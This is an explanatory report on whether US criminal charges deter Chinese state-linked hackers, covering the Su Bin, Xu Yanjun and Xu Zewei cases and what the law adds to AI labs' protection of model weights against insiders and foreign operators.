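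The seven Chinese cases named 24 people, and police had arrested two of them. They arrested Su Bin, a businessman, in Canada and Yu Pingan, who was accused of hacking three companies, in Los Angeles. Hinck and Maurer identify five arrested people across all the countries, none of whom was a serving officer. Prosecutors had not charged any high-ranking official.

A hacker's risk of arrest is lower than 6 per cent, because that figure covers only people whom prosecutors have identified and charged. Even 6 per cent is far below the threshold of roughly 30 per cent that Tyler cites. The count ends in 2019, and the table above lists another 30 people in cases from 2020 onwards.

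Hinck and Maurer argue that deterrence is a poor way to judge these cases, because prosecutors can have other reasons for bringing them:

| Purpose | How charges can help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Prosecutors publish evidence that they must be ready to prove in court | Details supporting an earlier claim that North Korea hacked Sony Pictures |
| Disruption | Investigators seize servers, and other companies learn the hackers' methods | The 2014 takedown of a Russian criminal's network of infected computers |
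| Redress | Victims learn who attacked them and see the government respond | Charges against Iranians after American banks demanded action |
| Joint action | Allies have evidence on which to base their own accusations | Statements by several governments about Russian hacking of the chemical weapons watchdog |
| Further penalties | Other departments can add sanctions or export bans | Restrictions on a Chinese chipmaker in the week of its indictment |
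| International norms | Each case marks conduct that Washington considers unacceptable | Support for the G20's commitment against commercial hacking |

Several of these benefits do not require an arrest. But officials have also repeatedly promised deterrence, and the best-known criticism of the charges assumes that deterrence is their purpose.

### What a charge costs an officer or a contractor

Goldsmith and Williams call the indictment strategy "a magnificent failure" when judged on the public record and against its stated aims. They argue that indictment does little harm to the accused, who cannot travel to some countries and may be embarrassed but rarely face trial.

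Hinck and Maurer (2019) reply in *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?* that the United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries, so the accused risk arrest in much of the world. They may also lose the chance to do business or keep money there. But Hinck and Maurer admit that these effects are hard to assess, because nobody has followed in detail what happened to most of the accused.

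In 2020, John Demers, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, conceded that a military officer "is very rarely deterred by the possibility of indictment", according to Nextgov's *Why pay attention to indictments of foreign hackers?* He was more hopeful about deterring young contractors, who might worry about never getting a job in Europe.

Low pay should strengthen this threat. Many Chinese contract hackers earn less than $1,000 a month, according to a former FBI analyst quoted in The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024). Even i-Soon's cheapest inbox sold for at least ten times such a hacker's monthly pay. In the leaked messages, i-Soon's staff complained about their pay and threatened to look for other work, so some might well have valued the chance to work abroad.

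But the threat is still small if charges are rare. Suppose a hacker who earns $12,000 a year has a one-in-ten chance of finding a job abroad that would pay $40,000 a year more for ten years. Losing that chance would cost the hacker $40,000 on average, which is more than three years' pay. If prosecutors ever name only one such hacker in a hundred, the expected loss falls to $400. (These figures, apart from the wage, are invented.)

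An indictment could ruin a company owner who sells software in Europe or needs American investors. But Wu sold mainly to Chinese agencies, which had no obvious reason to stop buying. Judging by his joke, an FBI wanted poster might even impress some of them.

Boyusec is the best example of a contractor that charges seem to have hurt, since it closed so soon after them. But researchers had publicly tied it to the MSS six months earlier, and the agency may have stopped using the company because its cover was gone. Its hackers could also have found similar jobs elsewhere. Hinck and Maurer treat the effect of charges on contractors as an open question, and i-Soon's behaviour since then is a reason for pessimism.

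Earlier American pressure may have made contractors more important. Adam Meyers, an executive at the security company CrowdStrike, told CNN that China relied more on companies like i-Soon after the 2015 agreement, partly because it could more plausibly deny responsibility for what they did and partly because the Chinese military was reorganised. If the charges against PLA officers contributed to this shift, they moved work to people who are in theory easier to deter but who also hack on their own initiative.

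### What it costs the Chinese state

According to Goldsmith and Williams, China's gains from hacking include billions of dollars in commercial benefits and a huge store of information about Americans, far more than the accused could ever lose. Defenders of the charges largely accept this, but answer that an indictment can make hacking slower and more expensive even if it does not persuade Beijing to stop.

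Once prosecutors publish a group's methods, the hackers have to replace their tools and perhaps reorganise. Bund (2020), in *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, cites CrowdStrike's finding that three Chinese groups, APT1 (the PLA's Unit 61398), APT3 and APT10, stopped operating in their original form after charges described their work. Groups from Iran, Russia and North Korea responded much less.

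This is some of the best evidence that the charges have an effect, but three groups are a small sample. Hackers also change their tools when a security company exposes them, so a proper test would compare groups that prosecutors charged with similar groups that only researchers had exposed. The qualification "in their original form" also matters, because the same people may have continued under another name. Chengdu 404 was still in business after its officers were indicted.

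Even a temporary disruption could help an AI company, because models go out of date quickly and a thief who has to spend six months rebuilding may end up with a much less valuable one. But hackers can also learn from an indictment how investigators caught them. Hinck and Maurer expect some groups to become more careful as a result, which would make their next theft harder to detect.

### Theft that continued

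Goldsmith and Williams's simplest point is that the hacking did not stop. Some of the thefts in the 2017 and 2018 indictments took place after Xi's promise in September 2015. WABE's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don’t They Deter Cyberattacks?* also reported that attacks had not fallen as indictments multiplied. Later cases strengthen the point, because i-Soon allegedly hacked American targets from 2016 to 2023, a period that covers every case in the table above from Boyusec to APT40.

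Still, there might have been even more hacking without the charges. But Hinck and Maurer agree that charges do not seem to hurt foreign governments enough to make them stop. They compare the cases to the "persistent enforcement" used against organised crime, in which police keep making arrests and seizing money without expecting to end crime altogether.

The comparison is reasonable, but police fighting organised crime can usually arrest somebody. The arrest rate for state hackers is 6 per cent, so enforcement against them consists mostly of publicity and seizing servers. Hinck and Maurer also warn that once foreign governments come to expect such cases, each new one puts less pressure on them.

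### Naming without punishing

Goldsmith and Williams go further and argue that the charges may do harm. They compare the situation to one in which burglars steal billions of dollars' worth of goods, and the government proudly charges a few of them and tries almost none. Other burglars would conclude that the houses were easy to rob. Similarly, they argue, other governments conclude from an indictment with no real punishment that American companies are badly defended and that Washington will not retaliate.

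Bund, like Hinck and Maurer, replies that bringing no charges could look even weaker. Now that charges are routine, their absence might suggest that Washington accepts the hacking. This is a better argument for continuing the policy than for having started it, because the earlier charges created the expectation of more.

Charges can also win support from allies. Bund counts at least 13 governments that supported the United States after the APT10 indictment, including at least six whose countries the group had attacked. Many governments are willing to criticise China but cannot trace a hack themselves, so evidence that American prosecutors are prepared to defend in court is useful to them. As of 2020, though, Hinck and Maurer had found no ally that had brought similar charges.

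The strongest response to critics who call indictments weak is that they can lead to real penalties, and the facts on this point have changed since 2018. The Justice Department wanted sanctions on several Chinese companies to accompany the APT10 charges, but Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked them to protect trade talks. As late as 2020, Robert Williams wrote that the United States had never used its hacking sanctions against China.

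The United States has since sanctioned Chinese hackers repeatedly. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned two of the APT31 hackers and a Wuhan company that it called a front for the MSS. It sanctioned Yin in January 2025, and Zhou and Zhou's company that March. PAIPA also gives officials another way to punish foreigners who profit from stolen secrets. These measures weaken the claim that Washington only names hackers, but they may have little effect on hackers whom Chinese agencies pay in China.

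Export bans can do much more damage to a company that depends on American technology. In 2018, the Commerce Department cut off the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua's American supplies in the same week that prosecutors indicted the company over designs stolen from Micron. The company was acquitted in 2024, more than five years after losing those supplies.

Public charges also expose Americans to retaliation. Former US government hackers have said they fear arrest in China or Russia. China detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian, in response to Canada's arrest of an executive of the Chinese company Huawei at the request of the United States. Hinck and Maurer think China would probably react the same way if the United States arrested one of its hackers.

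## State operators who were arrested abroad: Su Bin, Xu Yanjun and Xu Zewei

Most of the foreign hackers and spies whom American prosecutors charge stay where American allies cannot arrest them, but three men accused of stealing for the Chinese state were arrested abroad at the request of the United States. Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a businessman who guided Chinese military hackers, in 2014. Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), in 2018, after he traveled there to collect secrets from an engineer. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, an alleged MSS contractor, in 2025, after he flew there for a holiday.

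All three ended up in American custody, so working for a foreign state does not always keep a person out of an American prison. But such arrests are rare, and Xu Yanjun, the only intelligence officer among the three, went home after serving a third of his sentence.

### Su Bin and the military's hackers

Su ran an aviation business in China and knew which American aircraft designs were worth stealing. From October 2008 to March 2014 he worked with two hackers in the Chinese military, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*. He emailed them the names of people, companies and technologies to target. One of the hackers broke into their systems and sent Su lists of the files he could reach, and Su told him which to take. Su translated some of the stolen files into Chinese. He and the hackers also wrote reports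 for the PLA's General Staff on how valuable the information was.

Their targets included Boeing's C-17 transport plane and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. The Register (2016) reported that the group claimed to have taken 630,000 files on the C-17 alone. Su admitted that he did it for money and hoped to sell the data himself, so his motives were closer to the i-Soon contractors' than to a soldier's.

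Canadian police arrested Su Bin in the summer of 2014 (the Justice Department says July, Hinck and Maurer say June). He waived extradition and went to the United States in February 2016. The next month he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy covering both the hacking and the illegal export of military designs.

Su had faced up to 30 years in prison, according to the Associated Press' *Businessman gets nearly 4 years for hacking Boeing*, but the plea agreement capped his term at five years. The judge gave him 46 months and a $10,000 fine, The Washington Times (2016) reported. Gong, the engineer who stole files from an American military supplier as an insider, got the same prison term. If the two years since Su's arrest counted towards his sentence, he had less than two left to serve.

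John Carlin, whose Justice Department division helped bring the case, has claimed that the arrest affected Beijing more than the publicity around it suggested. He has an interest in the case's success, but his claim is plausible because a prisoner can tell investigators who asked for the files and who received them.

### How the FBI and GE Aviation drew Xu Yanjun to Belgium

Xu Yanjun joined the MSS in 2003 and rose to deputy division director in Jiangsu province, where his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. He usually did this without leaving China, according to the appeal court's opinion in his case, *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024). He and his colleagues invited engineers from foreign companies to lecture in China and paid them a fee and their travel costs. Chinese aviation experts met Xu beforehand to learn what he wanted, then questioned the guests. Xu used a false name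 and posed as an official of a provincial science association.

While the guests were at dinner, MSS officers hacked or copied the computers in their hotel rooms, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. Xu Yanjun also recruited insiders at a French engine maker's site in China and had one of them plant malware on the laptop of an employee visiting from France.

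In March 2017 someone from a Nanjing university used LinkedIn to invite David Zheng, a GE Aviation engineer in Cincinnati who specialised in composite fan blades, to give a talk. (He is not Xiaoqing Zheng, the other GE engineer.) David Zheng replied that he could not share the company's proprietary information. But he did not tell GE about the invitation, and before the trip he copied five restricted training files to his own computer without permission. He gave the talk, met Xu Yanjun and came home with $3,500.

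The FBI looked into the trip and interviewed Zheng that November. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. From then on, the FBI controlled the conversation with Xu. The Justice Department says the FBI posed as Zheng, while Davis writes that Zheng contacted Xu at the FBI's direction.

GE Aviation helped make the offer convincing. When Xu asked in January 2018 for details of the company's design process, he received a two-page GE document with a label warning that it was proprietary. The label would also have made it hard for him to claim later that he thought the material was public. In February he asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work computer.

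Zheng then told Xu that he could not visit China that spring because GE needed him in Europe. Xu agreed to meet him there and asked him to bring the computer and a copy of the files on a portable drive. Zheng insisted on meeting in Belgium. Xu suggested a coffee shop, where other GE employees would be less likely to see them.

Belgian police arrested Xu and an MSS colleague on 1 April 2018. Xu had $7,000 in envelopes, a stack of blank memory cards and photographs of Zheng and his family. The two men had four phones between them. Somebody remotely wiped one soon after the arrest, but investigators recovered messages and documents about Xu's intelligence work from the others.

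The threat of punishment had not stopped Zheng from copying the training files, but it probably gave him a strong reason to help the FBI once agents were questioning him. The FBI was therefore able to reach an officer in Jiangsu through an engineer it could arrest in Ohio. This required a company willing to let investigators use its name, its employee and one of its documents, and to let contact with a known spy continue for months when it could have dismissed Zheng and blocked the contact.

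### Twenty years in prison, then an exchange

Xu Yanjun was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. Belgium extradited him in October 2018, and in November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets.

Prosecutors found section 1831 much easier to apply to Xu Yanjun than they later did to Ding, because a career MSS officer clearly meant to benefit the Chinese government. It also didn't matter that Xu never obtained the fan blade design.

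Judge Timothy Black sentenced Xu Yanjun to 20 years in November 2022. The sentencing guidelines depend on financial loss, so the court had to estimate how much GE would have lost if the theft had succeeded. Probation officials started from the $107 million that GE said it cost to develop an engine, which gave a range of roughly 22 to 27 years. Judge Black instead assumed that a Chinese rival would have taken 1 per cent of GE's business for one year, which gave a loss of about $50 million and a range of 17½ to 22 years. He imposed the 15-year maximum for economic espionage and added five years from the theft counts.

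On appeal, Xu argued that prosecutors had combined separate schemes into one conspiracy, because the lectures of 2013 and 2014 had little to do with the approach to GE. Davis and two other judges disagreed in July 2024, holding that a single agreement to steal aviation secrets was enough, even if it covered several companies over five years. They also upheld the sentence and rejected his objections to the testimony of James Olson, a former CIA counterintelligence chief who had explained to the jury how spies recruit people.

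Xu Yanjun had served almost 80 months when President Biden freed him. *Executive Grant of Clemency* (Biden, 2024) reduced his sentence to time served, on condition that he leave the United States and never return. Fox News dates the order to 22 November 2024.

The release was part of an exchange in which China freed Mark Swidan, Kai Li and John Leung, three Americans whom Washington considered wrongfully detained. Biden also granted clemency to two other Chinese prisoners, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*. One was Ji Chaoqun, an agent of Xu's who had studied in Chicago and joined the US Army. The other was a former doctoral student convicted of child pornography offences. TRT World (2024) reported that China said the United States also handed over a fugitive whom Chinese police had sought for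 years.

### Xu Zewei's holiday in Italy

Italian police arrested Xu Zewei on 3 July 2025 as he left a plane at Milan's Malpensa airport, where he had landed with his wife. A Texas court had issued a warrant in November 2023, according to The Record's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US*. Prosecutors did not publish the charges until five days after the arrest, according to the Justice Department's announcement.

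According to the indictment, Xu Zewei hacked for the MSS's Shanghai bureau while working for a company called Shanghai Powerock Network. In February 2020 he allegedly told an MSS officer that he had broken into a Texas university's network. Three days later the officer allegedly told him to open the mailboxes of specific virologists and immunologists because they were researching COVID-19. Prosecutors also accuse Xu of taking part in the Hafnium campaign, which exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software and compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. He and his partners allegedly searched a law firm's mailboxes for terms that included "Chinese sources" and "MSS".

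The Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese state-sponsored contract hacker extradited from Italy* lists nine counts:

| Charge | Counts | Longest prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud and conspiracy to commit it | 3 | 20 years |
| Intentional damage to a protected computer | 2 | 10 years |
| Obtaining information by unauthorised access | 2 | 5 years |
| Conspiracy to hack and commit related crimes | 1 | 5 years |
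| Aggravated identity theft | 1 | 2 years, on top of any other term |

The maximum sentences add up to 97 years, although The Record reports 77. Judges rarely impose sentences near these totals. As in the i-Soon case, prosecutors have brought no charge under the Economic Espionage Act.

Xu Zewei says he is the wrong man. At his first hearing in Milan, he suggested that someone might have hacked and used his account, his lawyer told Reuters (2025). His wife says he is an IT manager at Shanghai GTA Semiconductor, according to Security Affairs' *Italy moves to extradite Chinese national to the U.S. over hacking charges*. That does not contradict the indictment, because the alleged hacking ended in June 2021 and he could have changed jobs in the four years before his arrest. The Italian courts ruled only on whether to extradite him for trial, so their decisions do not settle whether he is the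 right man.

His lawyers also argued that the accusation was political, and Italy's constitution forbids extradition for political crimes. In *A Digital Whisper*, Pompili describes an email to her newspaper, Il Foglio, from someone who claimed to be a law student in Rome. The sender, whom nobody has identified, wrote in stiff, ungrammatical Italian, made the same constitutional point and recommended interviewing Xu's lawyer.

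A Milan appeal court approved Xu Zewei's extradition in January 2026, and Italy's highest court rejected his challenge on 16 April, according to ANSA's *Italy extradites Chinese ‘hacker’ to the United States*. Giorgia Meloni's government then made the final decision, and Italian officials handed him over on 25 April. His lawyers told Il Sole 24 Ore (2026) that they learned of the handover from press reports and a call to the prison.

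China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "fabricating charges through political manipulation" and told Italy to "immediately correct its mistake". The ministry left the exchange out of its official transcript, according to NTD's *Italy Extradites to US a Chinese National Suspected of Hacking for Beijing*. If so, Beijing may have wanted to protest to Italy without drawing attention to the case at home.

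Xu Zewei appeared in a Houston court on 27 April 2026 and stayed in custody pending a detention hearing set for 30 April. He denies the charges, and no trial date or verdict has been announced. His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, is still at large.

### Why prosecutors keep some charges secret

The warrant for Xu Zewei was 20 months old when he flew to Milan, but prosecutors had kept it secret. He probably would not have made the trip if the FBI had publicly named him as wanted. Prosecutors used the same approach against Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei executive whom Canadian police detained in 2018. Her case began with a sealed indictment, according to Global News.

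Hinck and Maurer note that prosecutors who seal an indictment in the hope of an arrest give up the benefits of publicity. The choice is also hard to reverse. Publishing the charges against Xu Zewei gave Zhang Yu a reason to stay in China, so arresting one defendant probably made it much harder to arrest the other.

Secret charges may still deter people who are not named in them. If prosecutors always published their charges, a hacker who was not on the wanted list could travel safely. Because some charges are secret, nobody who has hacked for the MSS can be sure of that. After the extradition, Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, encouraged this worry by saying that the protection hackers enjoy in China "does not extend the moment you cross a border" (The News, *Chinese hackers vulnerable to US arrest if they travel, says FBI official*).

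But a hacker who takes the risk of arrest abroad seriously can avoid foreign travel and keep hacking. This limits how much the threat can deter, however long the prison sentence.

Demers, the former Justice Department official, hoped to deter young contractors, who have the most future travel to lose. Xu Zewei was in his late twenties at the time of the alleged hacking. When police arrested him, he was in his thirties and seems to have had an ordinary job. Someone starting out at a company like i-Soon would face the same risk of arrest on every trip to Europe for years after the last payment.

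### Which countries hand people over

| | Su Bin | Xu Yanjun | Xu Zewei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested in | Canada | Belgium | Italy |
| Reason for being there | Not stated by prosecutors | FBI lure | Holiday |
| Time from arrest to handover | About 19 months | About 6 months | Nearly 10 months |
| Sentence | 46 months | 240 months, commuted after about 80 | No verdict announced |

Canada, Belgium and Italy are all NATO members with extradition treaties with the United States. Countries like these include most of the places in the West where a Chinese engineer might want to work, study or go on holiday. The risk of arrest is much lower in a country that has no such treaty, or that depends more on Beijing than on Washington.

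Even in Europe, a treaty does not guarantee extradition. In July 2026, three months after Xu Zewei's extradition, an Italian court blocked the return of a Texas man charged with capital murder (Hartmann, 2026, *Italian court blocks Lee Gilley's extradition over sentencing concerns*). Hacking and trade secret charges do not carry the death penalty, so the same objection would not help a hacker. The objection that a case is political might have a better chance in another country, especially if the accused were a serving officer. Italy's government made the final decision on Xu's extradition after the courts had ruled, so a cabinet that wanted a trade deal with China could have refused it.

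### Whether Chinese services have stopped sending people abroad

There is no public evidence that the MSS or the PLA has tightened its travel rules because of these arrests. Xu Yanjun went to Belgium less than four years after Canada arrested Su, with a colleague and phones full of work messages. His office evidently did not think a meeting in Western Europe was very dangerous.

Xu Zewei's holiday is weaker evidence. Even if the charges are true, he may have stopped working for the MSS years before the trip, and an intelligence service has less control over where a former contractor travels.

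The Belgian operation would be hard to repeat. The trial and the appeal opinion explained how the FBI did it, and an MSS officer who knows the case will now be suspicious of an American engineer who cannot come to China but can meet in Brussels. MSS officers could stay in China and lose little, since most of Xu Yanjun's guests came to him there. They would lose access to engineers who refuse to visit China, who may well include AI researchers whose employers discourage the trip.

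### What an exchange does to the penalty

An American judge sentenced Xu Yanjun to 20 years in prison, but Beijing got him back in less than seven. A Chinese officer who knows about the exchange has considerably less reason to fear arrest. The invented example of the Shanghai officer assumed that an arrest would cost the officer $3 million, so the risk of arrest had to exceed about 5 per cent to outweigh the cost of refusing an order. If the officer expects an exchange to cut the cost of arrest to $1 million, the risk has to exceed 15 per cent.

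But operators can't count on being exchanged. Xu Yanjun waited more than six years, and his exchange was possible only because each government held prisoners the other wanted. Beijing also has more reason to recover its own officers than freelancers. Su served his sentence without any known exchange, and a contractor whose agency would rather deny knowing him should probably expect the same. Exchanges therefore weaken the threat of prosecution most for career officers, whom it was already least likely to deter.

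An arrested officer can be more useful in a negotiation than several indictments, even if the arrest deters nobody. In exchange for Xu Yanjun, Washington secured the release of prisoners including Swidan and Leung. Swidan had been in custody since 2012 and was under a death sentence on drug charges, according to USALI's *This Week in Asian Law*. Leung was serving a life sentence. Soon after the exchange, the State Department also lowered its warning about travel to China.

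### Foreigners detained in return

The drawback of such arrests is that the other government can detain people in return. In August 2014, weeks after Canadian police arrested Su, Chinese state security officers detained Kevin and Julia Garratt, a Canadian couple who ran a coffee shop near the North Korean border. China accused Kevin Garratt of spying and held him for two years. Beijing never acknowledged a connection, but Canadians widely saw the case as retaliation. The apparent retaliation supports Carlin's claim, because China would have had little reason to start a dispute with Canada over Su if it did not care about him.

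China repeated the method after Meng's arrest, detaining the Canadians Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor nine days later. Both flew home in September 2021, on the day Meng reached a deal with American prosecutors that led to the dismissal of the charges against her.

China was already holding Swidan and Li when Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, so it cannot have detained them because of him. But it could exchange them when it wanted him back, and a government that has seen such an exchange work has a reason to hold foreigners for the next one.

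Canada suffered both times for carrying out an American request, which may make other governments slower to agree to such requests. The people at risk are those who happen to be in China, which for an American AI company could include employees visiting their parents. Chinese officials might value these employees both as bargaining chips and for what they know.

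## What the law adds to an AI lab's security against each threat

An AI lab can expect the law to deter some of its own staff but to do very little against a foreign government's hackers. Nobody has measured these effects at AI labs, so the ratings below are judgements based on cases such as Ding's, Williams's and Xu Zewei's.

| Threat | Chance of detection | Chance of arrest after detection | Likely punishment | What the law adds |
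|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee leaving for a rival or a start-up | Moderate; good if the lab checks its logs before the last day | High | Loss of the job, a lawsuit, and anything from probation to a year or two in prison | Deterrence, and an injunction while few copies exist |
| Employee paid or pressed by a state | Low for one quiet copy | High while the person stays in the country | Several years in prison | Some deterrence, and a reason to report or cooperate |
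| Employee ready to flee | Low to moderate, with only days to act | High before the flight, very low after it | Prison if agents are quick, otherwise exile | Disruption, if the FBI arrives in time |
| Operator hacking from abroad | Low to moderate, often after the files have gone | Very low | Sanctions and fewer safe places to travel | Attribution, and occasionally disruption |

### An employee leaving for a rival or a start-up

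The law helps most against an engineer who takes files to another American company, because that engineer usually wants to keep living and working where courts can reach them. The new employer also has something to lose. OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer within weeks, so he lost the most obvious use for xAI's files long before any trial. A founder who moves to China has less to fear from a court order, though sanctions may make investors more cautious.

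Prosecution and trade secret law protect files much better than ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, warns that former employees may not realise that something they know is proprietary. Some of the most valuable techniques are simple enough to leak in a conversation at a party. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that someone who described a training method over drinks meant to steal it, and no log would record the conversation. Limiting who learns the method can do more to prevent such leaks than the threat of prosecution.

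### An employee paid or pressed by a state

A state can threaten an employee as well as outbid other buyers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists bribery, extortion and placing trained candidates in jobs among the ways to steal a model. In its stock market filing, Anthropic warns that it expects more applicants with false identities and that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). A false name makes an arrest harder, especially if the person works remotely from another country.

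Heavy penalties can help a foreign intelligence service control its recruit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a service persuades someone to do a small favour, then tells them it was a serious and possibly criminal breach and threatens to report them unless they do more. A longer possible sentence makes the threat more effective. A lab can weaken the threat by promising to treat employees leniently if they report an approach early, even if they have already broken a rule. Prosecutors made a similar bargain with David Zheng, the GE Aviation engineer whose cooperation led to Xu Yanjun's arrest.

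Early reports are valuable because a foreign service may have to approach several employees before it finds one who will help. If each employee independently has a 30 per cent chance of reporting an approach, and the service tries five, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The threat of prison gives each employee a reason to report, so it can help expose the service before it reaches someone who would take the money.

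### An employee ready to flee

OpenAI may have faced this threat in 2026. On 30 September, its staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Nine days later, FBI agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI says Alfozan and two relatives had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, according to *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026).

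These are allegations, and the complaint does not explain what the employee wanted to do with the recordings (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

The conference room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September. On 5 October, a camera that had since been installed in the room filmed him looking behind the television. The same day, security staff found a second recording board in a bag with his wallet and identity card.

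Prosecutors charged him under the Wiretap Act, with a maximum of five years in prison, rather than with trade secret theft. The charge covers an attempt to record, so they don't have to prove that the device captured a secret. That would have been difficult because, according to Gioino, nobody could recover or decrypt the files on its memory card. A simpler charge with a lower maximum can be more useful than a serious one if it lets agents arrest a suspect before a flight.

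The threat of prison probably does little to deter someone who expects to be out of reach before anyone notices the theft. It works a little better on someone who would leave behind a house, unsold shares or family they want to visit. The useful measure for the lab is the number of days between first suspecting someone and calling the FBI. In Ding's case, Google called two days before his flight.

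### An operator hacking from abroad

Police rarely arrest the state-linked hackers whom American prosecutors charge. If the hackers stay in China, a lab can expect legal action to produce a public accusation, perhaps the seizure of some servers, and details of the hackers' methods that help other companies block them.

Governments can make accusations without going to court. In September 2026, three American agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cyber security agency CISA) warned about "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). They accused six AI firms in China of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). The warning may help prepare for sanctions. But distillation needs only access to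 a model's answers, so a lab can act sooner by finding and closing the accounts used for it.

### RAND's five kinds of attacker

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts for its 2024 study and ranked attackers by what they can put into a single operation:

| Category | Typical attacker | Rough limit for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
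| 3 | Criminal gang, or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million; an insider has fewer resources but much better access |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A top state's highest-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The five security levels match the five categories of attacker. A lab at level 3, for example, can probably stop attackers in the first three. Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level.

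RAND assumes that attackers in the top two categories have their government's protection, because its definitions of those categories list "legal cover" among the resources a state provides, alongside its ability to intercept communications. The experts considered an attacker's willingness to take the risk when they estimated how feasible each attack is, so in principle a credible threat of arrest could make an attack less likely, mainly when the attacker is an insider.

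A recruited insider is hard to place in this ranking because the person has both an employee's access and a state's money and expertise. A lab at level 3 may be safe from a disgruntled engineer working alone but lose its weights to one backed by a foreign intelligence service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend that labs at level 4 divide secrets so that no single employee can reach all of them. They concede that planted employees remain hard to detect.

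### What the labs say they are doing

Some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That commitment covers attackers up to RAND's third category, just below state attackers, against whom the law is also weakest. In 2024, RAND considered security level 5 "currently not possible" and thought labs would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

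Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a dedicated team that continuously checks who has access to each part of the model infrastructure and how they use it. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has hired people from intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles in its offices. Meta keeps other employees out of the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

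Most of these measures address people who are physically present or already on the payroll. They make theft harder and also produce the evidence that prosecutors need. A measure such as encrypting the weights produces less of that evidence.

### Why stolen weights are a hard case for punishment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND says at least one leading model, and arguably two, leaked irreversibly, citing unplanned releases at Meta and the French company Mistral. Even if a court orders someone to delete leaked weights, it cannot find every copy.

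Someone who has a model's weights needs little else to use them. RAND mentions only two requirements, the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. In 2024 it estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could also remove a model's safeguards and redistribute it. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, says that very large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal takedown requests more useful against them. Such requests could help against a company that rents servers in Virginia, but not against a government ministry that uses its own servers.

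A model's value also falls while lawyers prepare for trial. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a rival could match a stolen model with little more than 1 per cent of the original computing power after 51 months, the time between Ding's first upload and his sentence. After 39 days, the time xAI needed to get an order against Li, the rival would still need about 90 per cent. An early injunction can therefore protect most of a model's commercial value, almost all of which would be gone by the time of a verdict four years later.

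The model's rapid loss of value should also make theft less attractive, since the thief has less time to profit and faces the same possible prison term. But an insider who is paid in advance doesn't bear that loss, and a state may want to use the model immediately.

One success may be enough for a state. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run operations of the fourth category more than 100 times a year. If 20 of them target one lab and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent. Halving either the number of attempts or each attempt's chance of success would reduce that to about 40 per cent. Better security can lower each attempt's chance of success, but a lab has no dependable way to reduce the number of attempts.

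Weights are easier to protect than Ding's notes in one way, because they are much larger. Frontier models take up terabytes, and RAND's fourth security level includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. If that limit were one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes would take 23 days. The lab would have time to notice the transfer, stop it and perhaps identify an insider who still worked there. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits, and some thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate use.

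### The parts of the legal threat that a lab controls

A lab cannot choose the sentence or make prosecutors take a case, but it supplies much of the evidence.

| Practice | How it supports a charge or a suit |
|---|---|
| Access logs that identify a person | Show who copied the files, when, and whether they had permission |
| Marked secrets | Help prove reasonable secrecy measures, and that the thief knew the files were secret |
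| Signed agreements | Create a duty of secrecy; breaking it is an improper means of getting or revealing a secret |
| Exit checks | Find copying early; a false written statement is evidence of knowing theft |
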